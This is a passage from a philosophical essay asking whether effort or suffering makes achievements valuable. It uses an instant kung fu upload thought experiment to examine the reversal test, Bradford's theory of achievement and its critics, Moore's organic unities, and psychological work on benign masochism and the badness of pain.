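### If 67 hours is good, would 670 be better?

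People may also prefer training simply because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with the reliable supply preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep it.

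Bostrom and Ord distinguish this bias from attachment. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap it, about 90 per cent kept what they had. The students may just have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be a mistake. Anthony may be fond of his years of training in the same way, but that would not be a reason for the next novice to refuse the cable.

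Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the bias. If someone thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad, she needs to explain why the present amount is better than a higher or lower one. Most amounts of most things could be improved by a small change one way or the other, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were already the best. In Bostrom and Ord's example, people who oppose raising intelligence seldom want to lower it, so they need to explain why the present level should be ideal.

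We can ask the same question of someone who thinks it would be a pity to learn to drive instantly. If 67 hours of learning is better than none, would 670 be better still? Almost nobody would want cars with controls so awkward that learners needed ten times as long. But the 67-hour figure depends on things like the design of cars and the standard of the driving test, and nobody chose it because it was good for people.

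Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the status quo is sometimes better. Making everyone four inches taller would probably not be worth the trouble, because people have built their houses and vehicles for the present range of heights. They also discuss defences of the status quo based on evolution, risk and the danger of turning someone into a different person. These defences give little reason to prefer learning to drive by practice over an upload. Humans did not evolve to need 67 hours to learn to drive, and the thought experiment assumes that the upload is safe and leaves the learner the same person.

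A defender of struggle has a better answer. She can say that zero hours of learning is too few without claiming that 67 is ideal, since 50 or 100 might be better. She can also say that effort has diminishing returns. The first hours behind the wheel may give a learner the satisfaction of mastering something difficult, but the six-hundredth would add little and would take time from the rest of her life. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* hours of learning are worth 20√*h* − *h* to the learner, leaving aside the value of being able to drive. The 20√*h* stands for the benefits of learning, which grow ever more slowly, and the −*h* for the time taken from other things. Zero hours are then worth 0, 67 hours about 97, and 670 hours about −152. The best amount is 100 hours, so the defender can reject both the upload and the 670 hours while accepting that 67 is not ideal.

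Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to include a best point. An upload is a very large change, since it removes the learning altogether. They also mostly set aside the view that a result can be worth less because of how it came about, which is close to what Anthony's admirers believe. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of answering it.

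Diminishing returns explain how some effort could be better than none or a great deal, but not why people should spend that effort on driving rather than swimming. Another of Bostrom and Ord's tests, the double reversal test, is more useful here. Suppose traffic becomes so complicated that learning to drive takes 134 hours, and a partial upload brings this back down to 67. Most people would welcome it. Years later the roads become simple again, and with the upload new drivers need no lessons. If they shouldn't give up the upload just so that they have to spend 67 hours learning, Bostrom and Ord would say, there was a good case for it in the first place, even without the traffic.

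Hardly anyone who already had uploads would give them up when learning to drive. Members of a kung fu club might well give them up, because training is part of what they joined for. A preference for the status quo couldn't explain that choice, since their status quo would be having the skill without the work. But they might miss the exercise or one another's company more than the effort.

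## Difficulty as the source of an achievement's value

The philosopher Gwen Bradford developed her theory of achievement in the article "The Value of Achievements" (2013) and the book *Achievement* (2015). She argues that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement good in itself. If she is right, premise 4 of the argument about human values, that effort or suffering adds value, is true because effort adds value.

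### What counts as an achievement

In a guest post for the series *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford observes that every achievement has a process that ends in a product. An acorn's growth into an oak does too, so an achievement must have something more. The product doesn't have to be valuable, though sometimes it is, as with a cure for cancer. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great by climbing Everest, although there is nothing especially good about being on top of a mountain, and getting there by helicopter would not have been an achievement.

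Achievements as different as climbing Everest, writing a novel and baking a soufflé are all difficult. Tying one's shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most people. Learning to drive is also an achievement, but driving to the shops isn't one for an experienced driver.

Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, so that an activity is difficult for someone if it takes enough intense effort from her. Hasko von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) describes how she defends this against the suggestion that complexity also makes things difficult. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes is simple but hard. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a nearly effortless activity, such as watching television, could become difficult just by going on long enough.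 The amount of intense effort needed for difficulty also varies with the kind of activity, and is lower for board games than for marathons.

The person must also bring about the product competently, which means roughly that she knows what she is doing. In a later paper, *Failure*, Bradford imagines a beginner called Charlie who swings at a golf ball while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one, however hard he swung. Luck can still play a part in real achievements, as it did in the development of penicillin.

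Bradford rejects Greco and Sosa's view that knowledge is itself an achievement. She defines achievement partly in terms of competence, and competence involves knowledge, so their view would make her definition circular. On her view, whether Neo knows kung fu is a separate question from whether he has achieved anything by learning it.

### The argument from the will

Hassan (2015), in another review of the book, quotes Bradford's example of two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual ups and downs, including writer's block and pressure from his editor. Jones has these troubles too, but his house also burns down with several months' work inside, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from severe depression. Bradford expects readers to feel that Jones's achievement is in some ways better. Since the novels are equally good, she attributes this difference to the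 extra difficulty.

People usually avoid difficulty, so she needs to explain how it could be good. Her explanation goes as follows:

- A. Exercising the capacities that are characteristic of human beings has final value.
- B. The will is one of these capacities.
- C. Doing something difficult takes intense effort, and to exert effort is to exercise the will.
- D. So doing something difficult has final value.

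Statement A expresses perfectionism, a theory of value that goes back to Aristotle and is unrelated to wanting everything to be flawless. Its supporters like it because it gives a single explanation of why things as different as knowledge and friendship are good. On this view, both are good because they involve using abilities, such as reason, that make people what they are.

Statement B is Bradford's addition, since earlier perfectionists did not usually include the will. She identifies the relevant capacities by asking whether nearly everyone exercises them and whether they seem worth developing. Von Kriegstein thinks the second test is less straightforward for the will than she suggests. Some people who agree that the will is worth developing may be thinking of Kant's good will, which a person exercises well by choosing what is morally right. Bradford's idea of the will is closer to Nietzsche's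 will to power.

Statement C relies on ordinary experiences of effort. Bradford's examples include getting out of a warm bed, lifting heavy shopping out of the car and concentrating during a boring lecture. She thinks people exert their wills in all of them.

Competence also adds value, because it exercises reason, and Bradford thinks that using the will and reason together in a single process adds further value. But difficulty matters most when comparing achievements, because she holds that, other things being equal, a more difficult achievement is more valuable.

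Bradford finds support for her view in people's hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and they do so in their free time, when they can do what they like for its own sake. She also imagines a utopia, discussed in Ian Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019), where people can get whatever they need at the touch of a button and cure boredom with a pill. She expects they would still set themselves challenges. A hedonist might reply that they would do so because they enjoyed it, and the section on hedonism considers Roger Crisp's version of this reply.

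The argument depends heavily on statement A. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein notes that Bradford offers no direct argument for perfectionism, but recommends it because it explains why the things people already consider good are good. He objects that this gives the theory little support if its defenders choose the list of human capacities to fit those opinions. If the will is on the list partly because people already admire difficult achievements, then perfectionism explains that admiration but does not show that it is justified. Someone who saw no reason to prefer Jones's achievement to Smith's could reasonably leave the will off the list.

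### Neo's success and Anthony's achievement

On Bradford's account, Anthony's mastery of kung fu is an achievement because his training was difficult, he knew what he was doing, and his efforts produced the skill. Neo's mastery is not an achievement, since he only sat in a chair for a few seconds. Even if he had lifted weights while the data package loaded, that effort would not have produced the skill.

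Bradford calls it a success when someone attains an end by their own efforts without much difficulty, as when they peel a banana or answer the telephone. Neo succeeded in this sense if he wanted to know kung fu and agreed to the upload for that reason, whereas Anthony both succeeded and achieved something.

For Bradford, an achievement consists of both the process and the product, and the extra value belongs to the whole. So Anthony's life contains something good that Neo's lacks, but his skill is no better than Neo's. Anthony's training also doesn't make his later victories more valuable. Neither master achieves anything by easily beating a beginner.

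It is harder to explain why it matters that Anthony's training worked. Suppose a classmate trained as hard and as sensibly as Anthony, but an illness destroyed his coordination just before he mastered the art. The classmate exercised his will and reason as much as Anthony did, so von Kriegstein objects that perfectionism cannot explain why achieving something is better than failing through bad luck. Yet most people think the Wright brothers' efforts were worth more because their aeroplane finally flew.

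Bradford accepted in her book that some failed attempts are achievements, since they can be difficult and competent. In *Failure*, she revises her perfectionism to give success a value of its own. She suggests that the purpose of practical reason is to attain ends, and that fulfilling this purpose is good. Anthony then has a good that his unlucky classmate lacks. But Neo also attained his end, so Bradford still needs the value of effort to explain why Anthony's history is better than Neo's.

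### Hirji's two poets

In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), the philosopher Sukaina Hirji denies that effort explains the value of achievements in general. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England with equal gifts for poetry. William goes to school and is then free to write in London. Judith has to do housework and marry young against her will. She learns what she can from her brother's books and writes sonnets on scraps of paper. William produces classics, while Judith's sonnets are middling.

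An achievement's essential value is the value it has just because it is an achievement. Judith probably had to overcome more than William did. If so, on Bradford's account, her achievement has more essential value than his. It also has more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poetry much better. Hirji thinks this is backwards, because the tragedy of Judith's life is that her circumstances prevented her from achieving what she could have.

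Bradford can reply that William's achievement is greater in other ways, since his poems have delighted people for centuries. Bradford can also reply that we may underestimate the determination Judith needed to write anything at all. Hirji therefore considers a version in which both make the same effort. William spends his on writing and revising, while Judith spends much of hers on finding time and persuading herself that her poetry isn't a trivial distraction. They exercise their wills equally, but only William makes full use of his talent.

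Hirji also discusses a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice without effort. Bradford says that the performance may be an achievement for violinists generally but not for him, because he finds it easy. She could add that his real achievement was becoming so good. Hirji replies that after months of practice the virtuoso might be proud of playing it easily, because the ease shows how far he has developed his ability. And if he hurt his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less than if he had played, even though he had done all the practice.

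Her own proposal keeps Bradford's requirement of competence but replaces the requirement of difficulty. She defines an achievement as a competent process that leads to a product and "tests the limit of an agent's perfectionist capacity". For her, these capacities include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and probably the will. Judith's achievement was great as an exercise of will but not as an exercise of creativity. A virtuoso can test the limit of his musical ability without straining.

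Neo fares better under this proposal than under Bradford's. If he performs a sequence of moves that only the best fighters can manage, he seems to test the limit of his ability as fully as Anthony would, even on the day of the upload. The performance could then be an equal achievement for both, although Anthony developed his ability himself and Neo received his from someone else.

Hirji's examples show that making an achievement more difficult does not always make it better, but not that effort has no value. She finds it plausible that the will is one of the valuable capacities, so she can agree that Anthony's years of hard training were good partly because they exercised the will, which is enough for premise 4.

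### Doing things the hard way

Bradford argues that even if difficulty is valuable, people need not make everything they do as difficult as possible. She considers someone who washes all her clothes by hand on a washboard. This would be hard work, but people have little reason to do it because they have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as raising a family or having a successful career. She adds that someone interested in old laundry techniques might take it up as a hobby.

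In a less appealing example from Dunkle, a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, under his skin before writing an essay. Bradford can say that this would usually make him write less competently. But Dunkle points out that if he somehow wrote just as well, the injection would make his essay a more valuable achievement on Bradford's account, which is hard to believe.

Hassan suggests that the source of the difficulty matters. Weightlifters add weight to the bar to make a lift harder, but they do not remove their own fingers. Removing fingers would be a bad idea for other reasons, but even if a lifter only numbed some fingers for an hour, it isn't clear that lifting the same weight would be a greater achievement. Adding weight makes the task itself harder, while numb fingers are an obstacle to it. If Hassan is right, the case of the two novelists is less convincing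 than it first seems, because a house fire and the death of a dog are not part of the difficulty of writing a novel.

Von Kriegstein (2017) argues in *Effort and Achievement* that effort adds nothing to an achievement if the person thinks it doesn't improve her chances of success. Suppose a man solves a problem by trial and error when a few minutes' planning would have saved him days. His effort counts if he thought his attempts were helping, but not if he had already decided that his method would never work. This principle excludes the writer's injection, since he knows it doesn't help him write. But it allows Jones's struggle with depression to count, because he had to struggle to finish his book.

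The principle also affects what training would be worth once uploads existed. Suppose a novice wants only to be good at kung fu and knows he could use the cable free of charge and without risk. If he trains for years anyway, he must believe that his effort is unnecessary, so it adds nothing to the value of his achievement. But von Kriegstein notes that people who do more than a goal requires have often adopted another goal. If the novice wants to master kung fu through training, his effort is necessary, so it counts. The section on goals that are good to pursue considers whether such a goal is worth having.

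### The clumsy and the gifted

Bradford's theory also seems to favour people with little talent. According to von Kriegstein, the best Bradford can say is that winning an Olympic gold medal was no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour would be for an eight-year-old, though it would have been remarkable for most swimmers. But many people think Phelps really has achieved more than the child, however hard the child tried.

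In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein defends part of Bradford's view. Students at college often admired those who did well without working, but he thinks they were admiring ability rather than achievement. If two students reach the same result with the same competence, the result is a greater achievement for the less able one, who had to work to make up the difference.

He also thinks that "effort" has two meanings. Absolute effort is the amount of mental and physical resources a person uses, while percentage effort is the share she uses of what she has available. Similarly, a billionaire who gives 31 million dollars to a political campaign, 1 per cent of his wealth, gives more money but a smaller share than a poorer man who gives 2,500 dollars, half of his. Absolute effort matters indirectly, because it tends to make success more likely. Percentage effort explains why a swim can be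 more of an achievement for a child than for Phelps, since the child comes closer to her limit.

One of Bradford's examples shows how an upload could affect percentage effort. A fairy godmother gives a runner ten times her usual capacity for effort for five minutes. The runner doesn't notice and carries on as before. Her absolute effort has not changed, but if she was already running as hard as she could, she is now using only a tenth of her capacity. If Neo's upload gave him more stamina as well as skill, a fight that would once have exhausted him might use only a small part of his capacity for effort.

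### Bad goals

Bradford thinks effort can have value even when its goal has little value in itself, as when someone climbs to a mountaintop. Evil goals are more awkward for her theory. As von Kriegstein explains, Bradford accepts that a successful art theft can be an achievement, and her theory implies that the thieves' effort and competence have some value.

She could avoid this by saying that a bad product cancels the value of the work that led to it, but she thinks this too strict, because an elaborate practical joke would then have no value as an achievement either. Instead, she says that the thieves' effort keeps its value, but that the loss of the paintings is bad, and so is devoting such effort to such an end. Von Kriegstein objects that this still allows an evil achievement to be good overall if it is difficult enough, the result she had tried to avoid.

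Anyone who finds this unacceptable could hold that effort has value only when its goal isn't evil. A trained assassin's years of practice would then be no better than an upload, but Anthony's training would keep its value as long as he used his skill harmlessly. This restricted claim is enough to support Premise 4.

### Other people's effort

Dunkle agrees with Bradford that difficulty makes achievements valuable, but he measures difficulty differently. On his competitive account, a task is difficult if it would take the average competitor more effort than such tasks usually take. Competitors are people who do, or have done, the same kind of thing, whether or not they are in an actual contest. A philosopher's book is a difficult achievement if the average philosopher would find it unusually hard to write, even if the philosopher who wrote it found it easy.

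Dunkle argues that this explains cases that Bradford's account can't. The capsaicin adds nothing to the writer's achievement, because other writers could produce the same essay without it. An effortless performance can be an achievement if most violinists would have to work hard to match it. Dunkle also imagines a novelist, Sofía, who spends a winter so absorbed in her writing that she finishes a draft in two months with hardly any strain. It becomes her most acclaimed book. She seems to have achieved something great, but on Bradford's account she has not, because the book did not take enough effort.

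Bradford might say that Sofía's real achievement was becoming a writer who could work like that. Dunkle answers by comparing two painters, Helga and Liam. Both have learned to work patiently and with little strain, and their careers are identical until Helga paints a masterpiece and Liam does not. Helga has surely achieved more, although both have become patient painters.

The account has more trouble with personal struggles. The guitarist Django Reinhardt injured his left hand and could fret with only two fingers. Dunkle thinks his performances should count for exactly as much as equally good ones by guitarists with four working fingers, and that it would be condescending to say otherwise, although it is natural to think the injury made his music a greater achievement. But relearning the guitar with two fingers was a different activity from learning it with four, so we should compare it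 only with similar feats.

Dunkle also drops the requirement of competence, so great achievements can be largely luck. On his view, a man who follows a dowsing rod across a desert and stumbles on a well-hidden treasure has achieved something valuable, because the average treasure hunter would have had to work hard to find it. Dunkle accepts this result, but it suggests an equally strange one about Neo. If uploading is one way of learning kung fu, then the first person to use the cable achieves as much as Anthony, because the average learner would need thousands of hours to reach the same standard. Dunkle could avoid this by treating uploading as a separate activity, as he does with learning to play with two fingers.

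### Two pianists

Suppose two pianists, Ruth and Karim, play the same difficult piece equally well. Ruth needed 2,000 hours of practice to reach this standard and Karim needed 10,000. Assume that every hour took the same intense effort, so that hours measure effort. Assume also that the average pianist would need 5,000 hours for this piece and 1,500 for an ordinary concert piece.

On Bradford's account, what matters is how hard each of them worked. Both put in more than the usual 1,500 hours, so if 500 extra hours are enough, learning the piece was an achievement for both. Karim put in five times as much effort as Ruth, so his achievement is more valuable, though not necessarily five times as valuable, since competence also counts.

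On the competitive account, the hours Ruth and Karim each spent are irrelevant. The piece takes the average pianist 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 hours more than usual. This figure is the same for both of them, so learning the piece was an equal achievement for each. If both now play it easily, performing it at the concert is not a further achievement for either on Bradford's account, but it can be for both on Dunkle's.

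Suppose that anyone can upload the ability to play the piece. On Bradford's account, a pianist who uploads it achieves nothing by doing so, while one who practises for 2,000 hours achieves at least as much as Ruth did. Practice would also count as difficult more easily, because uploading lowers the usual effort of learning a piece.

On the competitive account, the result depends on how many people use the upload. Suppose 90 of every 100 pianists upload whatever they want to play, and the other 10 practise as before. The average effort needed for this piece falls from 5,000 hours to 500, and for an ordinary piece from 1,500 to 150, so the difference between them falls from 3,500 hours to 350. If everyone used uploads, the difference would be zero. Someone who refused the upload and practised for 10,000 hours would then have achieved almost nothing by learning the piece, and no more than the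 people who uploaded it.

That is implausible, but Dunkle can avoid it by treating learning by practice as a different activity from uploading. The comparison then includes only people who practise, and the figure is 3,500 again. However, the calculation doesn't determine whether to count one activity or two, and Dunkle leaves the general question of how to classify activities for later work. Bradford's account gives a clearer reason to value practice in a world of uploads, because the learner's own effort counts whatever other people do.

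### What the argument implies about pain

Bradford's argument does not rely on suffering. For Bradford, effort has value because it exercises the will, so it would have the same value if Anthony had enjoyed every hour of his training. A toothache does not exercise the will, so it adds no value. So if people prefer Anthony's history for Bradford's reason, they are not strict masochists.

This defence would be weaker if effort were a kind of pain. Dunkle points out that the strain of writing feels very unlike a headache, and that an artist might call a work exhausting to make without agreeing that making it was painful. Some effort doesn't feel like a strain at all. Von Kriegstein imagines two equally gifted children, Billy and Liz, who get the same mark in a mathematics test. Billy loves mathematics and is absorbed in it, while Liz keeps wanting to think about a novel and is exhausted by the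 end. Von Kriegstein says that they put the same effort into the mathematics, but that Liz had the extra task of resisting the novel.

In his review, however, he notes that Bradford sometimes writes as if effort always involved overcoming inner resistance. If it does, Billy hardly exercised his will, and the value she describes belongs mainly to people who have to force themselves. Effort would then be more closely connected with unpleasantness, but Liz's reluctance would still matter only because it gave her will something to overcome, not because it was unpleasant.

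Bradford's case of the two novelists makes this harder to see, because Jones both works harder and suffers more than Smith, and readers may think better of his novel out of sympathy. On her account, his losses add to his achievement only if they made the book harder to write. If losing his house had made the book easier to write, by leaving him with nothing else to do, it would have been a lesser achievement, however miserable he was.

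Bradford also thinks that pain is bad in itself. She argues that people have a standing aim to feel good rather than bad, and that when they are in pain they get the opposite. So the bruises and sore muscles count against Anthony's training, even though the effort counts in its favour. It would have been better if he could have trained just as hard without them.

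## Effort and suffering told apart

Human values would be masochistic in the strict sense only if people valued the hours of training that Anthony hated, and valued them because they were unpleasant.

People who prefer Anthony's history because it was hard could hold any of these views:

- Strict masochism: suffering is valuable for its own sake.
- The organic view: suffering is bad by itself, but it can add value as part of something larger, such as a hard-won success.
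- The effort view: effort is valuable, and people tolerate suffering because it often comes with effort.

Premise 4, that effort or suffering adds value, can be true on all of these views. We can seldom tell from everyday remarks which view a person holds. A marathon runner may say that the pain makes the race worthwhile. If she is a strict masochist, she should also see some value in feeling the same pain at her desk. If she holds the organic view, she wants the pain only as part of the race. If she holds the effort view, she would be glad to run just as hard without it.

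### Organic unities

The organic view takes its name from "organic unities", the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore's term for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Moore argues that such wholes exist in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), using the example of being aware of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and awareness by itself can't be worth much either, since people are often aware of dull things. Yet awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable, so most of the value must come from the combination.

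Moore adds that a part has the same value within a whole as it has outside it. If Anthony's bruises are bad, they are still bad when he becomes a master, and any improvement is in the value of the whole.

He also distinguishes a part from a means. A dental patient puts up with the drill as a means to healthy teeth, and she would lose nothing if dentists found a painless treatment. But the hardship in a hard-won success is part of what makes the success hard-won, so no technology could remove the hardship and leave the same success. Imagining an upload is useful here because the upload removes the means to a skill, which lets people ask whether anything they valued has gone too.

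In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore separates the value something has "as a whole", which comes only from the combination, from the value it has "on the whole":

value on the whole = value as a whole + values of the parts

Suppose Anthony's skill is worth 10 and his suffering is worth −4. If the combination adds 7, the total is 13, and the hardship has made things better. If the combination adds only 3, the total is 9, and he would have been better off without the hardship. So the organic view has a strong version and a modest one. Someone who holds the modest version can see value in having come through a hard time and still wish it had been easier.

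Moore allows that adding something bad to a good whole might improve it, but he calls this doubtful and rejects it for real suffering. He thinks courage and compassion are admirable in themselves and require some awareness of evil, but the evil can be imaginary. An audience can pity King Lear although nobody has been turned out into a storm, and if Lear's sufferings were real, the pity would not make up for them. Moore concludes that there is no reason to think an ideal world would contain actual suffering. Where pain already exists, he thinks it is good that people endure it well. This implies that Anthony's fortitude improved his painful training, but that his teacher had no reason to add pain so that he could show it.

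The comparison with Lear suits compassion better than success, because an audience can pity an imaginary king but nobody can overcome a hardship that never happened. A supplier could give Neo false memories of broken ribs and lonely winters, but Moore thinks it is worse to respond to suffering one wrongly believes is real than to respond to what one knows is fiction. A defender of the strong version can therefore say that hard-won success needs real hardship. She would still have to show that hardship and success together add enough value to outweigh the pain. That is hard to show by the standards of *The Ideal*, since Moore thinks intense pain is a far greater evil than pleasure is a good.

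### Four ways to the same skill

A footnote in *Is Knowledge Insertion Desirable?* suggests a test to tell these views apart. Tillson imagines an upload that would be excruciating, and also one that would risk the person's life and limbs or take considerable skill to obtain. Danger calls for courage, and using skill to obtain an upload might be an achievement, so a test for the value of suffering should leave both out and vary only the pain.

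Imagine four people who end up equally good at kung fu. Two of them train for the same number of years with the same effort, but one enjoys it and the other is miserable. The other two upload the skill by cable. One feels nothing, while the other is in agony and suffers as much in total as the miserable trainee. His agony doesn't help transfer the skill, and he can't stop the procedure once it starts, so he needs no determination to finish.

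The table gives each case a value on each view. The rankings follow from the views and are not survey results. The skill is worth 10 in every case. Suffering adds 4 on the strict masochist's view and subtracts 4 on the other two. On the strong version of the organic view, combining suffering with a success won by training adds 7. On the effort view, effort adds 6. The table leaves out the pleasure of pleasant learning.

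| Case | Strict masochism | Organic view | Effort view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant learning | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Painful learning | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Painless upload | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Painful upload | 14 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but some of that order depends on the amounts chosen. If effort added 3 instead of 6, painful learning would be worth 9 on the effort view, which is less than a painless upload. Painful learning would also be worth 9 in the modest version of the organic view, and pleasant learning would be better.

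The ranking of the two uploads does not depend on the amounts. A strict masochist has to prefer the painful upload, because it gives the same skill plus some suffering. On the other two views the painless upload is better, because the suffering in the painful one is not part of a hard-won success and involves no effort. Probably few people would ask the supplier for the painful version. If people wouldn't ask for it, strict masochism can't be why they admire Anthony.

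Someone who chooses the painless upload might still be slightly masochistic in the strict sense, if they value suffering a little and comfort much more. For that person, the suffering in Anthony's training would also count against the training on balance, so something else would have to explain why they preferred Anthony's history.

A few people might choose the painful upload without being strict masochists. One might want to show that he could take it. Another might feel guilty about getting without effort what others had worked for, and regard the pain as atonement. This second motive resembles Moore's view that pain and wickedness together can be less bad than wickedness alone, although both are evils. Hare (1964) also mentions people who dislike a pain but accept it willingly for the purgation of sin. Swenson notes in *Pain and Value* (2006) that Moore tested for intrinsic value by asking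 whether a thing would be good if it existed in complete isolation. So suppose that Neo feels no guilt, that he will forget the agony immediately, and that nobody else will ever know about it. If he still wants it, he is probably a strict masochist.

We need to compare the two kinds of training to separate the effort view from the strong organic view. Ordinary examples help little because effort and suffering usually rise together, as they do for Bradford's unlucky novelist. They also rise together in the martyrdom effect (described in the next section), in which people give more to a charity when giving involves pain and effort. Hedonists would also choose the painless upload, so this choice cannot show whether people want anything besides pleasure.

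### People who like it to hurt

People do seek out unpleasant experiences. In *The Sweet Spot*, the psychologist Paul Bloom says he enjoys spicy curries, roller coasters and distance running, and claims that everyone is drawn to suffering. His short piece for the Next Big Idea Club, *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods*, adds people who poke at their sores or go to gyms to get punched in the face. Bloom calls these tastes benign masochism, a term he takes from another psychologist, Paul Rozin.

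Rozin first studied people who like chilli. Their mouths react as though something were burning them, but they know that nothing is. He thinks they enjoy realising that their bodies have been fooled, which gives them a sense of "mind over body". The same explanation could apply to roller coasters, where the rider's heart pounds although she is safe, and to sad films, where the viewer cries over people who don't exist.

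In 2013 Rozin and his colleagues published a survey of 243 students at the University of Pennsylvania and 147 other Americans recruited online. Participants rated how much they liked various experiences, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as they liked anything). The highest averages were for feeling physically active (60.4), thrill rides (56.5), exhaustion after long effort (55.2) and spicy food (55.0). Sad music scored 47.6. Flashes of cold pain, like the first few seconds in a shower that is too cold, scored 16.8.

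The participants liked exertion a good deal more than plain pain, which fits the effort view better than strict masochism. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the experiences and physical activity may not be unpleasant to begin with.

Rozin and his colleagues had never come across anyone who liked nausea or claimed to enjoy being bored. If people valued suffering as such, they should enjoy both as much as they enjoy chilli. Rozin and his colleagues suggest that nausea is a sign of something really wrong, so people can't easily treat it as harmless. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat leftovers containing hot peppers but do not come to prefer them, which suggests that the human taste depends on understanding that the burn is safe.

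Later work has treated benign masochism as a personality trait. PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* reports a study that linked the trait to a preference for experiences that are both intense and negative. But people end up enjoying these experiences too.

A hedonist can therefore easily reply that the woman who orders the hottest curry does so because she likes it, and that if she gets more pleasure than pain from it, she is maximising pleasure. In *Utilitarianism and Masochism*, a thread on a utilitarian internet forum, CosmicPariah (2012) had begun to doubt that the raw feeling of pain was inherently bad after meeting many well-adjusted masochists. Another contributor, DanielLC, answered that masochists find physical pain pleasurable, so they are not a counterexample to the view that displeasure is bad. A third, Arepo, thought masochists were a bigger problem for people who believe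 that no amount of pleasure can make up for even a pinprick of suffering. If the burn is at all unpleasant to the woman with the curry, people who believe this have to say she is making a mistake.

Late in the discussion, a contributor called Ubuntu remarked that people can't, by definition, like their own suffering, but may want it. Rozin's participants like experiences that most people would expect to be unpleasant. A strict masochist would have to want an experience that stayed unpleasant, and want it because it was unpleasant.

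But not all chosen suffering is fun, and Bloom says it has no single explanation. People may suffer to show others how tough they are, to call for help, or to feel a certain moral satisfaction. Someone with one of these motives need not enjoy the pain, so Rozin's mechanism does not cover her. She still wants the pain for what it does, and would have no reason to suffer if she could get the same thing without it.

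### Pain at the edge of the bearable

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks enjoying pain is more puzzling than the hedonist's reply suggests. In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure* (2014), he distinguishes it from merely enduring pain and from using pain for its effects, such as the mild euphoria of endorphins. The Roman hero Mucius Scaevola endured pain when he held his hand in a flame to intimidate the Etruscans, and he impressed them because it was awful. Klein observes that people who endure or use pain are usually happy to reach their goal without it, whereas people who enjoy pain would miss it.

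A student who puts up with sore muscles only to become good at kung fu will take an upload of the skill instead. One who enjoys the soreness may refuse because the upload would deprive her of something she likes, which is a reason a hedonist can accept.

A person can be glad of a pain without enjoying it. A patient who wakes from an operation may be delighted that his leg hurts, because it means the surgeons did not have to amputate. Anthony may likewise be glad that his muscles ache because it is a sign that he is getting stronger, in which case a painless sign would please him just as much.

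Klein himself proposes that people enjoy being near the limit of what they can bear. A child with a loose tooth pushes it until it hurts almost too much, stops, and then does it again. Klein suggests several reasons this might be pleasant. The experience can be new, it can be a way to grow, and in sexual masochism it can express trust. It can also give people a chance to exercise self-control, which they don't need when the pain is slight and can't maintain when it is too great.

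Rozin's survey gives this theory mixed support. The researchers asked some of the online participants whether their favourite version of an experience was the most extreme they could put up with. Of those who answered, 59 per cent agreed for roller coasters but only 24 per cent for painful massages, although deep massage is one of Klein's main examples. Many people who like painful massages apparently prefer them well within their limits.

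Klein believes such experiences really are painful and pleasant at once. A person feels a bodily sensation, finds it painful, and finds its painfulness pleasant. If Klein is right, people can value something unpleasant partly because it is unpleasant, which comes closer to strict masochism than anything in Rozin's account. But they value it because this particular unpleasantness pleases them. Klein points out that even self-described masochists typically like only specific kinds of pain in specific circumstances.

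### What makes pain bad

People can welcome pain, yet it is usually bad, and the simplest explanation is that it is bad because of how it feels. Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, calls this view dolorism. It does not easily explain pains that people enjoy, or pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but do not find it unpleasant.

Another answer is that pain is bad because people don't want it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends a view of this kind, according to Blog of the APA's *Why is Pain Bad?* (2025). This view explains why a pain that somebody relishes does her no harm. But Bradford replies that a toddler might, on a whim, dislike her mother's tender kiss. The dislike does not seem to make the kiss bad for her, so disliking something can't be all that makes it bad.

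Bradford's theory, reverse conditionalism, is that unpleasant feelings are bad because of how they feel, but a person's attitude can defeat this badness. In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) likewise argues that a sensation's badness could lie in how it feels, even if people might have felt the same sensation without disliking it. *Passé Pains* also places the badness in the feeling and offers a new account of pains that don't bother the people who have them.

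On Bradford's theory, Anthony's willingness to be sore could stop the soreness from counting against his training, but it would not make the soreness an advantage. Hawkins goes further in *Subjectivists Should Say*, arguing that unpleasant sensations are bad for people by default but good for those who like, enjoy or value them. If she is right, the agony of a painful upload would be good for someone who valued it. But its goodness would depend on that person's attitude, so it would give nobody else a reason to choose the same upload.

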